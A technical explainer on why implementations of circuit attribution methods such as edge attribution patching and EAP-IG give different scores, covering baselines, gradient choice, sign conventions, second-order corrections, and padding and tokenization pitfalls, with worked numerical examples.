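# Reproducing circuit attribution scores: why implementations disagree and how to find the cause

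## What an attribution score is and what agreement means

Circuit attribution is a family of methods for finding which parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. Researchers apply it mostly to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. The methods assign a number, called an attribution score, to each component or to each connection between components. Researchers keep the parts with the largest scores and call that subnetwork a circuit.

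Two teams that run the same published method on the same model can get different scores. How much this matters depends on what the scores estimate and what the teams want to conclude from them.

### Components and edges

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector called an embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Each head and MLP reads its input from a shared running sum through a linear projection and adds its output back to the sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the original token embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. After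 the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one number per possible next token, and computes probabilities from them.

The output of an attention layer is also a sum with one term per head, so each head can have its own score. Ordinary code concatenates the heads' results and multiplies them by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own block of the matrix and adding the products.

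Layers write to the stream by adding, so a head in layer 9 receives the output of a head in layer 2 as directly as it receives anything from layer 8. An edge can therefore join any component to any component in a later layer. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each. The total is exactly 32,491 if each head has three inputs (query, key and value) and each MLP also receives input from the heads in its own layer. In that case, 31,320 edges end at heads, 1,014 at MLPs and 157 at the logits.

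### Activation patching

Researchers use a pair of prompts and a metric to define the behaviour they want to explain. In one task that Hanna and colleagues use, the clean prompt is "The keys on the cabinet", which the model continues with "are", and the corrupted prompt is "The key on the cabinet", which it continues with "is". The metric is a number that separates the two cases, such as the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is".

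The corrupted prompt determines what the scores measure. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", with the answer "Rome". Pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark. Pairing it with an Italian version of the original prompt locates the components that represent the language of the text. If two teams use different corrupted prompts, debugging will not reconcile their scores, because they are measuring different things.

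Activation patching first runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves its activations. It then runs the model on the clean prompt, but overwrites one activation with its saved value and lets the rest of the computation proceed from there. It records how far the metric moves from its ordinary clean value, then repeats the clean run for the next activation, overwriting only one activation each time.

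Overwriting a node's output changes what every later component receives. Patching an edge replaces the source's output only in the sum that the target reads, and every other component still gets the clean version.

One can also copy in the opposite direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one, but Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not symmetric. Suppose component C produces the right answer only if both A and B supply it with clean information. Corrupting either A or B in a clean run breaks the behaviour, so both look important. Restoring only one of them in a corrupted run has no effect, because the other is still corrupted, so neither looks important. If C needs only one of the two, corrupting either one alone has no effect, while restoring either one recovers the behaviour. Both experiments are correct, but corrupting a component tests whether it is necessary,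 while restoring it tests whether it is sufficient. More generally, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that varying the metric and method could change interpretability results.

Patching takes a lot of compute because it needs one forward pass per edge (*Beyond Patching*, 2026). For GPT-2 small, that means 32,491 passes for every pair of prompts. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2024) left exact patching out of its GPT-2 small experiments because it required too much compute, and GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards.

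### From patching to a score

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed replacing all those passes with one gradient calculation. Write $z$ for an activation on the clean prompt, $z'$ for its value on the corrupted prompt and $M$ for the metric. Now slide the activation from $z$ towards $z'$, holding the rest of the input fixed. At the start of the slide the metric changes at the rate $(z' - z) \cdot \nabla M$, where $\nabla M$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to the activation. If that rate held all the way, it would equal the total change:

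$$M(z') - M(z) \approx (z' - z) \cdot \nabla M(z)$$

This is a first-order Taylor expansion. The largest term it omits is usually the second-order one, $\tfrac{1}{2}(z'-z)^\top H (z'-z)$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the gradient changes between $z$ and $z'$.

For edges there is one more step. A target's input is the sum of everything that earlier components wrote, so a small nudge to any one contribution moves that input by the same amount. It follows that all edges into a target share a single gradient, the gradient at the target's input, and Syed and colleagues use this to show that one backward pass is enough for the whole graph. Their method is edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from source $u$ to target $v$, with $t$ running over token positions and $n$ over $N$ pairs of prompts, the basic score is

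$$s(u \to v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\left(z'_{u,t} - z_{u,t}\right) \cdot \nabla_{v,t} M$$

Two forward passes supply the outputs and one backward pass supplies the gradients; the rest is subtraction and multiplication. Nanda estimates a 30,000-fold saving over exact patching for every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL. (That calculation copies clean activations into the corrupted run and takes the gradient there, the reverse of the EAP convention above.)

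In an example with one edge, one token position and vectors of length two, the source's clean output is (2, 1), its corrupted output is (0, 1), and the gradient at the target's input is (0.5, −1). The difference, corrupted minus clean, is (−2, 0), so the score is (−2 × 0.5) + (0 × −1) = −1.0.

The score is the predicted change in the metric, in the metric's own units. If the metric is a logit difference of 3.0 on the clean prompt, giving this target the source's corrupted output should lower it to about 2.0, with every other edge left unchanged. The negative score means that the edge supports the behaviour, while a positive score would mean that the edge works against it. The second coordinate has the steeper gradient but contributes nothing, because the source's output there is the same on both prompts.

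The prediction can be wrong even when it is calculated correctly. If the slope in the first coordinate shrank steadily from 0.5 to 0.25 along the way, exact patching would give −0.75. Such errors are common and sometimes large. Syed and colleagues compared estimated with exact scores on a task about completing Python docstrings and found an R² of only 0.27, with estimates that averaged about twice the correct size. Nanda found that the approximation works well for individual head outputs but poorly for the whole residual stream. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) ranked attention heads by both methods and measured Kendall rank correlations (1 means the same order) between 0.35 and 0.72, depending on the model and task.

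Two correct implementations of the same formula share the same approximation error, so they should match each other even when their scores are far from the exact patching results.

Implementations can disagree even when none has a bug, because one name covers several calculations. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the name edge attribution patching (EAP) for a component score computed with the gradient at the component's own output. *Beyond Patching* also derives component scores from EAP, but by summing the absolute scores of the edges attached to each component. Suppose a head has only two outgoing edges, with scores −1.0 and 0.7. The first method gives −0.3, because the gradient at the head's output is the sum of the gradients at its targets. The second gives 1.7, before counting any incoming edges.

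### Five levels of agreement

"The scores agree" can mean at least five things. In the table, the first implementation scores edges A, B, C and D at −1.0, 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1. Its circuit consists of the two edges with the largest absolute scores, A and B. Each row gives scores from a second implementation. In the top row everything matches, and in each other row the scores agree with the first implementation's at that row's level but at no stricter one.

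| Level of agreement | Second implementation: A, B, C, D | What the two share |
|---|---|---|
| Identical bits | −1.0, 0.6, −0.3, 0.1 | Every stored digit |
| Equality within rounding | −1.000001, 0.6, −0.299999, 0.1 | Values, up to the error of computer arithmetic |
| Equality up to a scale or sign | 2.0, −1.2, 0.6, −0.2 | Values, after division by one constant (here −2) |
| Same ranking | −0.9, 0.8, −0.2, 0.1 | Order by absolute score |
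| Same circuit | −0.7, 0.9, 0.1, −0.2 | The selected set, A and B |

Two teams with different hardware or batch sizes will usually not get bit-identical scores, even if neither has made a mistake. Computer arithmetic rounds after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Equality within rounding is therefore the strictest standard that makes sense between independent implementations. A looser standard is equality up to a constant factor, which must be the same for every edge. This factor typically comes from a difference in convention. For example, one team may sum over prompts while the other averages, or one may explain a loss while the other explains a metric, which flips every sign.

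Each level mostly implies the ones below it, with two exceptions. Flipping every sign reverses a ranking by signed score, though it doesn't change a ranking by absolute score. Rescaling the scores doesn't change the circuit if the selection rule is to keep the top 500 edges, but it can if the rule is a fixed cutoff. There is no standard cutoff. For the example circuits they draw, Syed and colleagues use 0.077 on one task, 0.244 on another and 0.009 on a third. A team that borrows one of these cutoffs but sums over prompts instead of averaging will get a far larger circuit from the same ranking.

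The level of agreement a study needs depends on its claim. Nanda recommends attribution patching mainly for drawing up a shortlist, which researchers then check with real activation patching. For that purpose, only the top of the ranking matters. Missing an important component is a more serious error than including an unimportant one, which adds only a few forward passes. A second implementation that returns the same shortlist has reproduced everything this use requires, even if all its scores are three times larger.

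Some claims can be reproduced only if the scores agree in sign or scale. In the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to work out which of two people receives an object, some heads push towards the correct name and others, the negative name movers, push against it. Syed and colleagues report average edge scores of −0.09 for the first kind and 0.31 for the second. Reproducing that contrast requires the signs to match. Reproducing their finding that the estimates are too large by about a factor of two also requires the scale to match, since an unintended factor of two would create or erase the finding.

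The loosest standard of agreement compares only the circuits. This may be enough for some claims, and it may be the only comparison possible when the two methods differ. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a library that offers EAP alongside ACDC, an older search method that removes edges one at a time as long as the metric stays close to its original value. ACDC outputs the set of surviving edges, so a user who cross-checks it against EAP compares sets of edges.

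Methods that agree loosely can still disagree about which components belong in the circuit. On GPT-2 small, Zhang and Wang found that head 11 in layer 4 ranks 7th under exact patching but 27th under attribution patching, so a cutoff of 20 heads drops it from the attribution patching circuit. Attribution patching still recovered 95% of the reference heads, but the omission matters if the study is about that head. Which method is closer to exact patching can also depend on the level of agreement measured. When Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG (a variant that averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts) with exact patching, EAP-IG came closer on the correlation of scores and EAP came closer on the overall ranking.

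So a weak level of agreement can be enough to support a conclusion, but it is poor evidence that the code is right, because a bug that shifts every score by a few per cent may leave this circuit intact and change the next one. For checking code, the sensible target is scores that are equal within rounding, after allowing for any constant factor that the two teams can trace to a stated convention.

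### The stages of the computation

Producing a circuit from a prompt takes several steps, and each involves choices that the formula above doesn't specify. A difference at one step carries into later steps, so a mismatch between two circuits may have started at any of them.

1. Tokens. The code converts the prompts into token numbers, adds any special tokens and pads shorter prompts so that it can process several at once.
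2. Weights. It loads the model at some numerical precision and may rewrite the weights into an equivalent form that is easier to analyse.
3. Hooks. It attaches functions to named points in the model, which save the activations and gradients that pass through.
4. Formula. It combines differences and gradients into scores, given a metric, a direction of patching and a sign convention.
5. Features. If the nodes are finer than heads and MLPs, it breaks activations down into the units of a separately trained sparse network. Attribution graphs, which trace a single prompt, are built from such units.
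6. Edge list. It decides which pairs of nodes count as edges, matches each score to its edge and selects the edges to keep.
7. Evaluation. It ablates everything outside the circuit, usually by substituting corrupted activations, and measures how much of the behaviour survives.

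## The scoring formula: baseline, gradient, metric and sign

Two teams should compare formulas before code, because the formula determines which number the code should produce. Edge attribution patching, for example, multiplies a change in activation by a gradient, but the method's name doesn't specify which run supplies the gradient, what value replaces the activation, which output the code differentiates, the order of subtraction, or when to take an absolute value.

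A small model with one activation, $a$, and the metric $M(a) = a^2$ shows what each choice does. The clean prompt gives $a = 1$ and the corrupted prompt gives $a = 3$. Patching in the corrupted value raises the metric from 1 to 9, so the true effect is 8. The gradient is $2a$.

### Which run supplies the gradient

EAP takes the gradient on the clean run, where it is 2. The activation changes by 2, so the score is 4, half the true effect of 8. Code that takes the gradient on the corrupted run gets 6 × 2 = 12. Both calculations are correct, but each uses a tangent to the same curve at a different point. Because the curve bends, the first score is too low and the second is too high.

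Readers can easily pick up the wrong choice from a paper. Zhang and Wang's introduction describes attribution patching as a linear approximation around the corrupted activation, but in their table of notation they take the gradient at the clean activation. In the example, implementing the introduction gives 12 and implementing the table gives 4.

With more than one component, the choice between the clean and corrupted gradient also changes what the score measures. Suppose the square is split into a product, $M = ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 3 on the corrupted prompt. Corrupting $a$ alone in the clean run moves the metric from 1 to 3, and the clean gradient with respect to $a$, which is 1, predicts this change of 2 exactly. Restoring $a$ alone in the corrupted run moves the metric from 9 to 3, and the corrupted gradient, which is 3, predicts this change of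 −6 exactly. Neither score has any approximation error, but they differ in magnitude by a factor of three because the first experiment tests whether $a$ is necessary and the second tests whether it is sufficient. That factor depends on the value of $b$, so in a real model it varies from edge to edge, and no single constant converts one list of scores into the other.

### What replaces the activation

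The baseline is the value that replaces the original activation. Researchers use the activation from a corrupted prompt, the mean activation over a dataset, or zero. If the mean in the example is 2, the true effect is 3 and the estimate from the clean gradient is 2. With a baseline of zero, the true effect is −1 and the estimate is −2. The sign changes because the zero baseline lowers the activation, while the corrupted and mean baselines raise it.

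In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) leave mean and zero baselines out of their main definition and point out that such values may never occur in a real run. Which baseline gives more accurate scores can depend on the model. Zhang and Wang tested attribution patching on indirect object identification (IOI), the task of working out which of two people receives an object. On GPT-2 small, the median error was 4.9% with activations from another prompt and 13.2% with zeros. On Pythia-410M, it was 13.3% with activations from another prompt and 9.4% with zeros.

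*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports a much worse failure with a mean baseline and the model's loss as the metric. Over five training runs of a two-layer transformer with 104,448 parameters, the correlation between predicted and measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59, and was negative in three. On Pythia-70m it was 0.05, though this was measured over just six layers and eight short passages. McCann blames the loss at least as much as the baseline, because a well-trained model is near a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is small and noisy, while the change to the mean is large.

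### Which number the code differentiates

KL divergence, which measures how far patching moves the model's output distribution from its normal one, is an extreme case of McCann's problem. It is never negative and is zero when nothing is patched, so, as Syed and colleagues point out, the unpatched run is a global minimum and every gradient there is zero. The metric $(a-1)^2$ has the same problem in the example, where patching raises it from 0 to 4 but the change estimated from the clean gradient is zero. If a team reports non-zero EAP scores for KL divergence, it is therefore either taking the gradient somewhere other than the clean run or ranking rounding errors.

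Some changes of metric leave the magnitude of every attribution score unchanged. The logit difference between two tokens equals the difference between their log-probabilities, since the normalising term is the same for both and cancels. Cross-entropy on the right answer is minus its log-probability, so switching between them only flips the sign of every score.

Switching the metric from log-probability to probability can change how edges rank when scores are averaged over several prompts. The gradient of a probability $p$ is $p$ times the gradient of $\log p$, so the switch multiplies every score on a prompt by that prompt's $p$. This preserves the ranking on a single prompt, but it gives prompts with a higher $p$ more weight in the average. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 on one prompt and 0.1 on another. In log-probability, edge A scores 1 and 0 on the two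 prompts and edge B scores 0 and 2, so B has the higher average, 1.0 to 0.5. In probability, A scores 0.9 and 0 and B scores 0 and 0.2, so A has the higher average, 0.45 to 0.10.

A component that raises the logits of all the candidate answers equally gets credit under a single-logit metric but none under a logit difference. Kramár and colleagues use the negative log-probability. They note that a logit difference is linear in the final logits, which may make attribution patching look more accurate, but that it depends on the choice of wrong answer. The gain in accuracy from linearity looks modest. For 128 neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found errors of 33.3% with the raw logit, 38.9% with the logit difference and 40.9% with log-probability, probability or cross-entropy, with overlapping confidence intervals.

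### Signs and absolute values

The sign of a score depends on the order of the subtraction and on whether the gradient is that of the metric or of a loss, defined as minus the metric. In the example, multiplying corrupted minus clean by the gradient of the metric gives +4. Reversing the subtraction or using the gradient of the loss gives −4. Doing both gives +4 again, so matching signs don't prove that two teams use the same conventions.

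Hanna and colleagues subtract the clean activation from the corrupted one and differentiate the loss. An edge that supports the behaviour then gets a positive score, because corrupting it raises the loss. The order of subtraction within the metric is a third choice that can flip the sign. For the prompt "The keys on the cabinet", their text gives the example metric as the probability of "is" minus that of "are", but their diagram uses "are" minus "is". Only the diagram's order fits the clean prompt, because its plural subject takes "are".

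Even the original EAP method appears with two opposite signs. According to *Edge attribution patching*, a documentation page for the circuit-finding library auto_circuit, the EAP paper subtracts corrupted from clean, its authors' code subtracts clean from corrupted, and auto_circuit follows the paper. However, the function printed on the same page subtracts clean from corrupted and multiplies the difference by the gradient of a loss. According to the page, the sign doesn't matter if one looks only at magnitudes.

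An implementation can take magnitudes before or after averaging over prompts, and the choice can change the score. If we add a second prompt pair to the example, with $a = 2$ on the clean prompt and $a = 1$ on the corrupted one, the clean gradient is 4 and the change is −1, so the pair's score is −4. Averaging first gives (4 − 4)/2 = 0, so the edge appears unimportant. Taking absolute values first gives (4 + 4)/2 = 4, the same score as the first pair alone.

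Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value after averaging when they define a component's true contribution, but before averaging when they estimate it, so that positive and negative effects can't cancel. They say that taking it before averaging follows Syed and colleagues. But auto_circuit's documentation describes its function as an exact replication of Syed and colleagues' code, and that function sums signed scores over prompts and token positions before taking the absolute value. Implementations of EAP based on these two accounts would therefore differ.

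### EAP-IG: averaging the gradient along a path

GELU, the activation function in GPT-2's MLPs, is almost flat over much of its negative range. If the clean activation lies on such a flat stretch and the corrupted one does not, the clean gradient is close to zero and EAP misses an edge that matters. EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced, borrows a remedy from integrated gradients, an older method for scoring input tokens. It runs the model on blends of the two prompts and averages the gradients:

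$$s(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, $L$ is the loss and $m$ is the number of steps. Hanna and colleagues use $m = 5$. Most of the extra computation comes from taking a gradient at each step.

A sum over a few points only approximates an average over the whole path, so the score depends on which points are used. The table applies several rules to $a^2$. It blends the activation directly and uses the metric instead of the loss so that the scores are positive.

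| Where the code takes gradients | Values of $a$ | Mean gradient | Score (true effect 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run only (EAP) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Corrupted run only | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Two steps, clean end included | 1, 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Two steps, corrupted end included | 2, 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Two steps, midpoints | 1.5, 2.5 | 4 | 8 |

In the published formula, $k = m$ is the clean prompt, and the sum leaves out $k = 0$, the corrupted prompt. The printed rule therefore gives 6 with two steps and reduces to EAP with one. The formula counts from corrupted to clean, which makes it a right-hand sum, but the same rule is a left-hand sum if you count from clean to corrupted. The terms "left" and "right" are therefore ambiguous unless the direction is also stated.

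A loop that runs from 0 to $m-1$ instead of from 1 to $m$ includes one endpoint of the interpolation path instead of the other, which changes the score from 7.2 to 8.8 at five steps. The gap between the two scores shrinks in proportion to $1/m$. A later release of a library can change the loop without renaming the method, so the safest check is to run the interpolation code on $a^2$ and see which score it returns.

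The blended prompts also make KL divergence usable, because its gradient is zero only at the clean end. The printed rule includes that end, so one of its five gradients is always zero.

A larger difference comes from what the code blends. EAP-IG blends the input embeddings, so every activation in the model changes at once. Hanna and colleagues mention a method from around the same time that blends node outputs instead. It needs more compute as models get deeper, and they found it performed about as well as EAP-IG. Zhang and Wang use a third version, which changes one attention head at a time and holds everything else at its clean value. With enough steps, this version recovers the head's exact patching effect, but EAP-IG doesn't with any number of steps.

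The product $M = ab$ shows why. Suppose $a$ and $b$ each go from 1 to 3 between the prompts. If only $a$ moves, the gradient stays at 1 and $a$ scores 2, which is its exact effect. If both move together, $b$ averages 2 along the way, so $a$ scores 4, and so does $b$. The two scores sum to 8, the total change in $M$, but neither equals the effect of patching that component alone. Moving each head separately takes a lot of compute. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so ten steps require 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this would take about 25 days per task on one GPU.

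### The second-order error and its correction

Zhang and Wang compute the second-order term that attribution patching omits, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in activation and $H$ is again the matrix of second derivatives. They divide its size by that of the estimate, $\hat\Delta$, to get a reliability score:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2|\hat\Delta|}$$

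In the $a^2$ example, $H = 2$ and $\delta = 2$, so the omitted term is 4. The estimate is also 4, so the reliability score is 1, meaning the leading error is as large as the estimate. Higher scores indicate less reliable estimates. Adding the omitted term gives 8, which is exact because the third derivative of $a^2$ is zero.

The correction needs only the Hessian-vector product (HVP) $H\delta$, not the whole Hessian. The code computes a differentiable gradient, takes its dot product with $\delta$, and differentiates the result. On Pythia-410M this took 2.8 times as long as plain attribution patching. When the change in activation is large, one correction can overshoot, so a multi-step version divides the path into $K$ pieces and applies a correction on each. The bound on the remaining error falls as $1/K^2$.

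These are six of Zhang and Wang's fourteen combinations of model and task. They tested models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma and Llama), ranging from GPT-2 small to Gemma-2-9B. Their main measure is the average error on the five components with the largest measured effects, divided by the range of effects. In the "greater-than" task, the model has to give an end year later than a start year, and in the "factual" task it has to complete a fact.

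| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step HVP | Five-step HVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

One-step correction reduced the error in thirteen of the fourteen cases and more than doubled it in the other, Pythia-410M on IOI. On factual tasks it left most of the error uncorrected. The paper's headline reductions of 72% to 90% for attention heads come from medians over all heads, so they are weak evidence of how well the correction works on the few heads that determine a circuit.

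The reliability score works best as a coarse filter. On Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 40% of all components. This caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. Most of the tests changed a single token, and none used a model above 9 billion parameters.

The correction is also ambiguous to reimplement. Zhang and Wang's definition corrects each component using only the second derivatives of the metric with respect to that component. An appendix describes a faster version that computes every component's correction from a single product. If the code perturbs all components at once, that product also includes the interactions between them. For $M = ab$, the score of 2 for $a$ is already exact and the definition adds nothing to it, but the joint product adds 2, giving 4.

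### Repairs for particular failures

Kramár and colleagues had earlier proposed a corrected method, AtP\*, for two situations in which attribution patching overlooks important components. In the first, an attention weight is already close to its maximum. Its gradient with respect to the query and key is then nearly zero, so the estimate is too, even if the corrupted query would shift the head's attention elsewhere. AtP\* recomputes the attention weights with the corrupted query or key and multiplies the actual change in the weights by the metric's gradient with respect to them. The linear approximation therefore applies only after the softmax, the function that produces the weights.

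The second situation is cancellation. Suppose a component adds 10 to the metric directly and subtracts 9 through later layers, so its true effect is 1. A 10% error in the indirect part can reduce the estimate to 0.1. AtP\* deals with this by running the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averaging the absolute values of the results. These scores have no sign, so they are comparable only with the absolute values of another team's scores.

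A reimplementation can go wrong even when its code has no bugs. Zhang and Wang found no official implementation of AtP\*, so they wrote their own from the paper. They describe the method's first part as linearising the softmax, but Kramár and colleagues recompute the softmax exactly. They describe the second part as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, and they list the method as needing the same compute as plain attribution patching, although the original needs a backward pass per layer. In their comparison, AtP\* cut the error on attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, but because of these differences, that result may be weak evidence about the method that Kramár and colleagues proposed.

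*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) describes Guided-AP, which patches a small sample of components exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to adjust the rest. On a single prompt, many errors share a sign, so the method shifts every unmeasured estimate by the sample's median error. It uses its remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates. On neurons of Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time for exact measurements alone. Corrections learned from earlier prompts reduced the error in average effects on a factual task by 75% to 79%. Zhang and colleagues caution that accurate scores for single components don't guarantee a faithful circuit. The random sample also complicates reproduction, because two correct runs with different seeds can shift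 the same estimate by different amounts.

### Telling approximation error from a bug

Correct implementations of the same formula share its approximation error, so closeness to exact patching is a poor test of whether code is correct. In the $a^2$ example, a team that gets 8 from the clean-gradient formula has a bug, even though 8 is the true effect.

Shrinking the change in activation distinguishes the two kinds of error. If $a$ moves from 1 to 1.01 instead of to 3, the true effect is 0.0201 and the estimate is 0.02, so the approximation error almost vanishes. Code that counts the gradient twice returns 0.04, and its result stays wrong by a factor of two however small the change becomes.

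Integrated gradients can be checked in a similar way, because its error along an isolated path should vanish as the number of steps increases. With 32 steps, McCann got correlations above 0.9995 between the scores and the measured effects on every run of the small transformer. McCann rightly treats this as a check on the arithmetic, since the scores and effects are equal by definition apart from error due to the step size.

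Zhang and Wang's results don't follow that pattern on IOI with Pythia-410M. Isolated integrated gradients had an error of 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35. Either the gradient changes too abruptly for 35 points to capture, or the estimate and the measurement differ in something besides curvature. They don't say which, so the remaining errors on that task are hard to interpret.

### Methods that rewrite the backward pass

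An attribution method has implementation invariance if it gives the same scores to any two networks that compute the same function. Plain gradients have this property because the gradient of the metric with respect to an activation depends only on the function that connects them. Code that computes this function through different intermediate steps gives the same gradient, apart from rounding. Integrated gradients also has this property because it is computed from plain gradients.

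Methods that replace the ordinary gradient with special rules for particular operations can give different scores for the same function, depending on how the code computes it. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the model's output and divides it among the inputs, one operation at a time. AttnLRP, a version for transformers, splits the amount equally between two factors when the model multiplies them. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem with $x_1 x_2 x_3$, where the inputs are 2, 3 and 4 and the output is 24. If the code multiplies the first two inputs first, the third receives 12 and the others 6 each. If it multiplies the last two first, the first input receives 12 and the others 6 each. The output and the gradients are the same in both cases, and removing any one input changes the output by 24.

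You et al. confirmed the effect in a small attention model without a softmax, where the code can multiply the query, key and value matrices in either order. The softmax in ordinary attention prevents this, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect is in a standard language model.

RelP (relevance patching) applies the same idea to circuit attribution by replacing the gradients in attribution patching with propagation coefficients. The proof by You and colleagues concerns AttnLRP, not RelP, but the same question applies to any method that attaches rules to operations. Many attribution tools also use a rule of this kind when they freeze the scale of a normalisation layer.

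If a rule halves the gradient at every multiplication, two programs that both compute $a^2$ and apply the rule as written can get different scores. In code that computes the metric as $a \times a$, a gradient of 0.5 flows back through each factor, for a total of 1, and the score is 2. In code that calls a built-in squaring function, which the rule doesn't cover, the full gradient of 2 flows back and the score is 4.

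## Batching, padding and rounding

Teams usually compute attribution scores for several prompts at once, in a batch. A transformer processes each row of a batch separately, so in exact arithmetic a prompt should get the same score alone as in a batch. If it doesn't, the usual causes are padding, averaging and rounding. Errors in padding and averaging can be any size and need fixing. Rounding differences are hard to avoid, but their size depends partly on settings that a team can choose.

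### Padding and position numbers

A batch is a rectangular array, so the code has to fill out the shorter prompts with padding tokens, either after the text (right padding) or before it (left padding).

In GPT-style models, each position reads only from itself and earlier positions, so right padding can't affect the real tokens before it. But the last position in a shorter prompt's row is a padding token. Code that reads the metric there gets the right number for the longest prompt in the batch and a meaningless one for the others. The error disappears when a prompt is run alone, because there is no padding. auto_circuit's reference function for EAP selects the logits with one slice for the whole batch, which works only if the answer comes at the same position in every row.

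Left padding puts the last real token of every prompt in the last column. The developer who added batched generation to Hugging Face's GPT-2 recommends it for this reason in *Batch generation with GPT2*. But it also puts the padding before the text, so the real tokens attend to it unless the code supplies an attention mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks which positions to attend to.

A correct mask isn't enough for GPT-2, because the model also adds a learned vector for each position number. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Padding to the left of the inputs, GPT2LMHeadModel gives different answer*, wangkuiyi put four correctly masked padding tokens in front of "Hello, my dog is cute". GPT-2 continued the unpadded prompt with a sentence about a puppy, but with padding it kept repeating "hello". The padding had shifted every word by four positions. The fix is to set each token's position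 to the running total of the mask, minus one. For a mask of 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, this numbers the real tokens 0 to 4, the same as without padding.

Pythia and Llama use rotary position encodings, which make attention depend on the distance between two tokens. Moving every token by four positions leaves the distances unchanged, so code with this bug can pass a test on Llama and fail on GPT-2.

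Left padding can also produce NaN ("not a number") values. Under the causal mask, the first padding token can attend only to itself. If the padding mask blocks that too, the softmax has no positions left to weight and returns NaN. A user in the PyTorch forum thread *Left padded transformer input with causal mask* got NaN for every padded sequence after combining the two masks. Because EAP sums over positions, a single NaN makes the edge's score NaN, though this failure is obvious.

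Padding contributes nothing to an EAP score when it is handled correctly. With right padding, the activations at padding positions can differ between the clean and corrupted runs, but the gradient there is zero because no earlier position attends to them. With left padding, the mask makes the gradient zero. To check this, a team can print the score at each position before summing. If a padding position has a non-zero score, the mask is wrong or the code is reading the metric from the wrong position.

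### What TransformerLens masks, and the circuit-tracer report

TransformerLens is a widely used library for reading and changing activations. In the May 2026 source code shown in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), the older model class builds a mask automatically only if the tokenizer is set to left padding or the model is reusing stored keys and values. In other cases it uses no mask unless the caller supplies one, which is safe for prompts with right padding.

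Errors can arise when the tokenizer's padding-side setting doesn't match the tokens. For example, if a team pads on the left by hand while the setting is still "right", TransformerLens builds no mask, so the real tokens attend to the padding, and in GPT-2 their position numbers also shift. Calling the library's own mask function doesn't help, because with the setting on "right" it treats only trailing padding as padding (*transformer_lens.utilities.tokenize_utils module*). The EAP function in auto_circuit passes tokens without a mask, so it relies on whatever mask the model builds.

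circuit-tracer, a library for building attribution graphs, can run on top of TransformerLens. In the project's issue 67, a user reported that outputs for a batch differed from outputs for single prompts, and cited a TransformerLens issue and a proposed fix. The TransformerLens source confirms that the library can run padded prompts without a mask. That makes a masking error a plausible cause of the user's problem, but it doesn't confirm it, since rounding also makes batched and single outputs differ.

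There is no clear sign that the padding problem has been resolved. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) announces a new loader that runs Hugging Face's own version of each model instead of a reimplementation, but doesn't mention a padding fix. Old code still runs through a compatibility layer, so two teams that both report using TransformerLens may be running different model code. Until the cause is settled, it is safer to pass an explicit mask or batch only prompts of equal length.

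### Start tokens and pairs of unequal length

Many models are trained with a special token at the start of each text. TransformerLens adds one by default, even for models trained without it, because attention heads tend to attend to the first position when no other token is relevant. Hugging Face's GPT-2 tokenizer adds none by default. If one team uses TransformerLens and another uses the Hugging Face tokenizer, both with default settings, their models receive different inputs from the same string.

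In "The keys on the cabinet", the word "keys" is at position 1 without a start token and at position 2 with one. Code written to patch "keys" at position 1 will patch "The" instead if a new library adds a start token. The corrupted prompt also begins with "The", so the two activations are identical and the score is zero.

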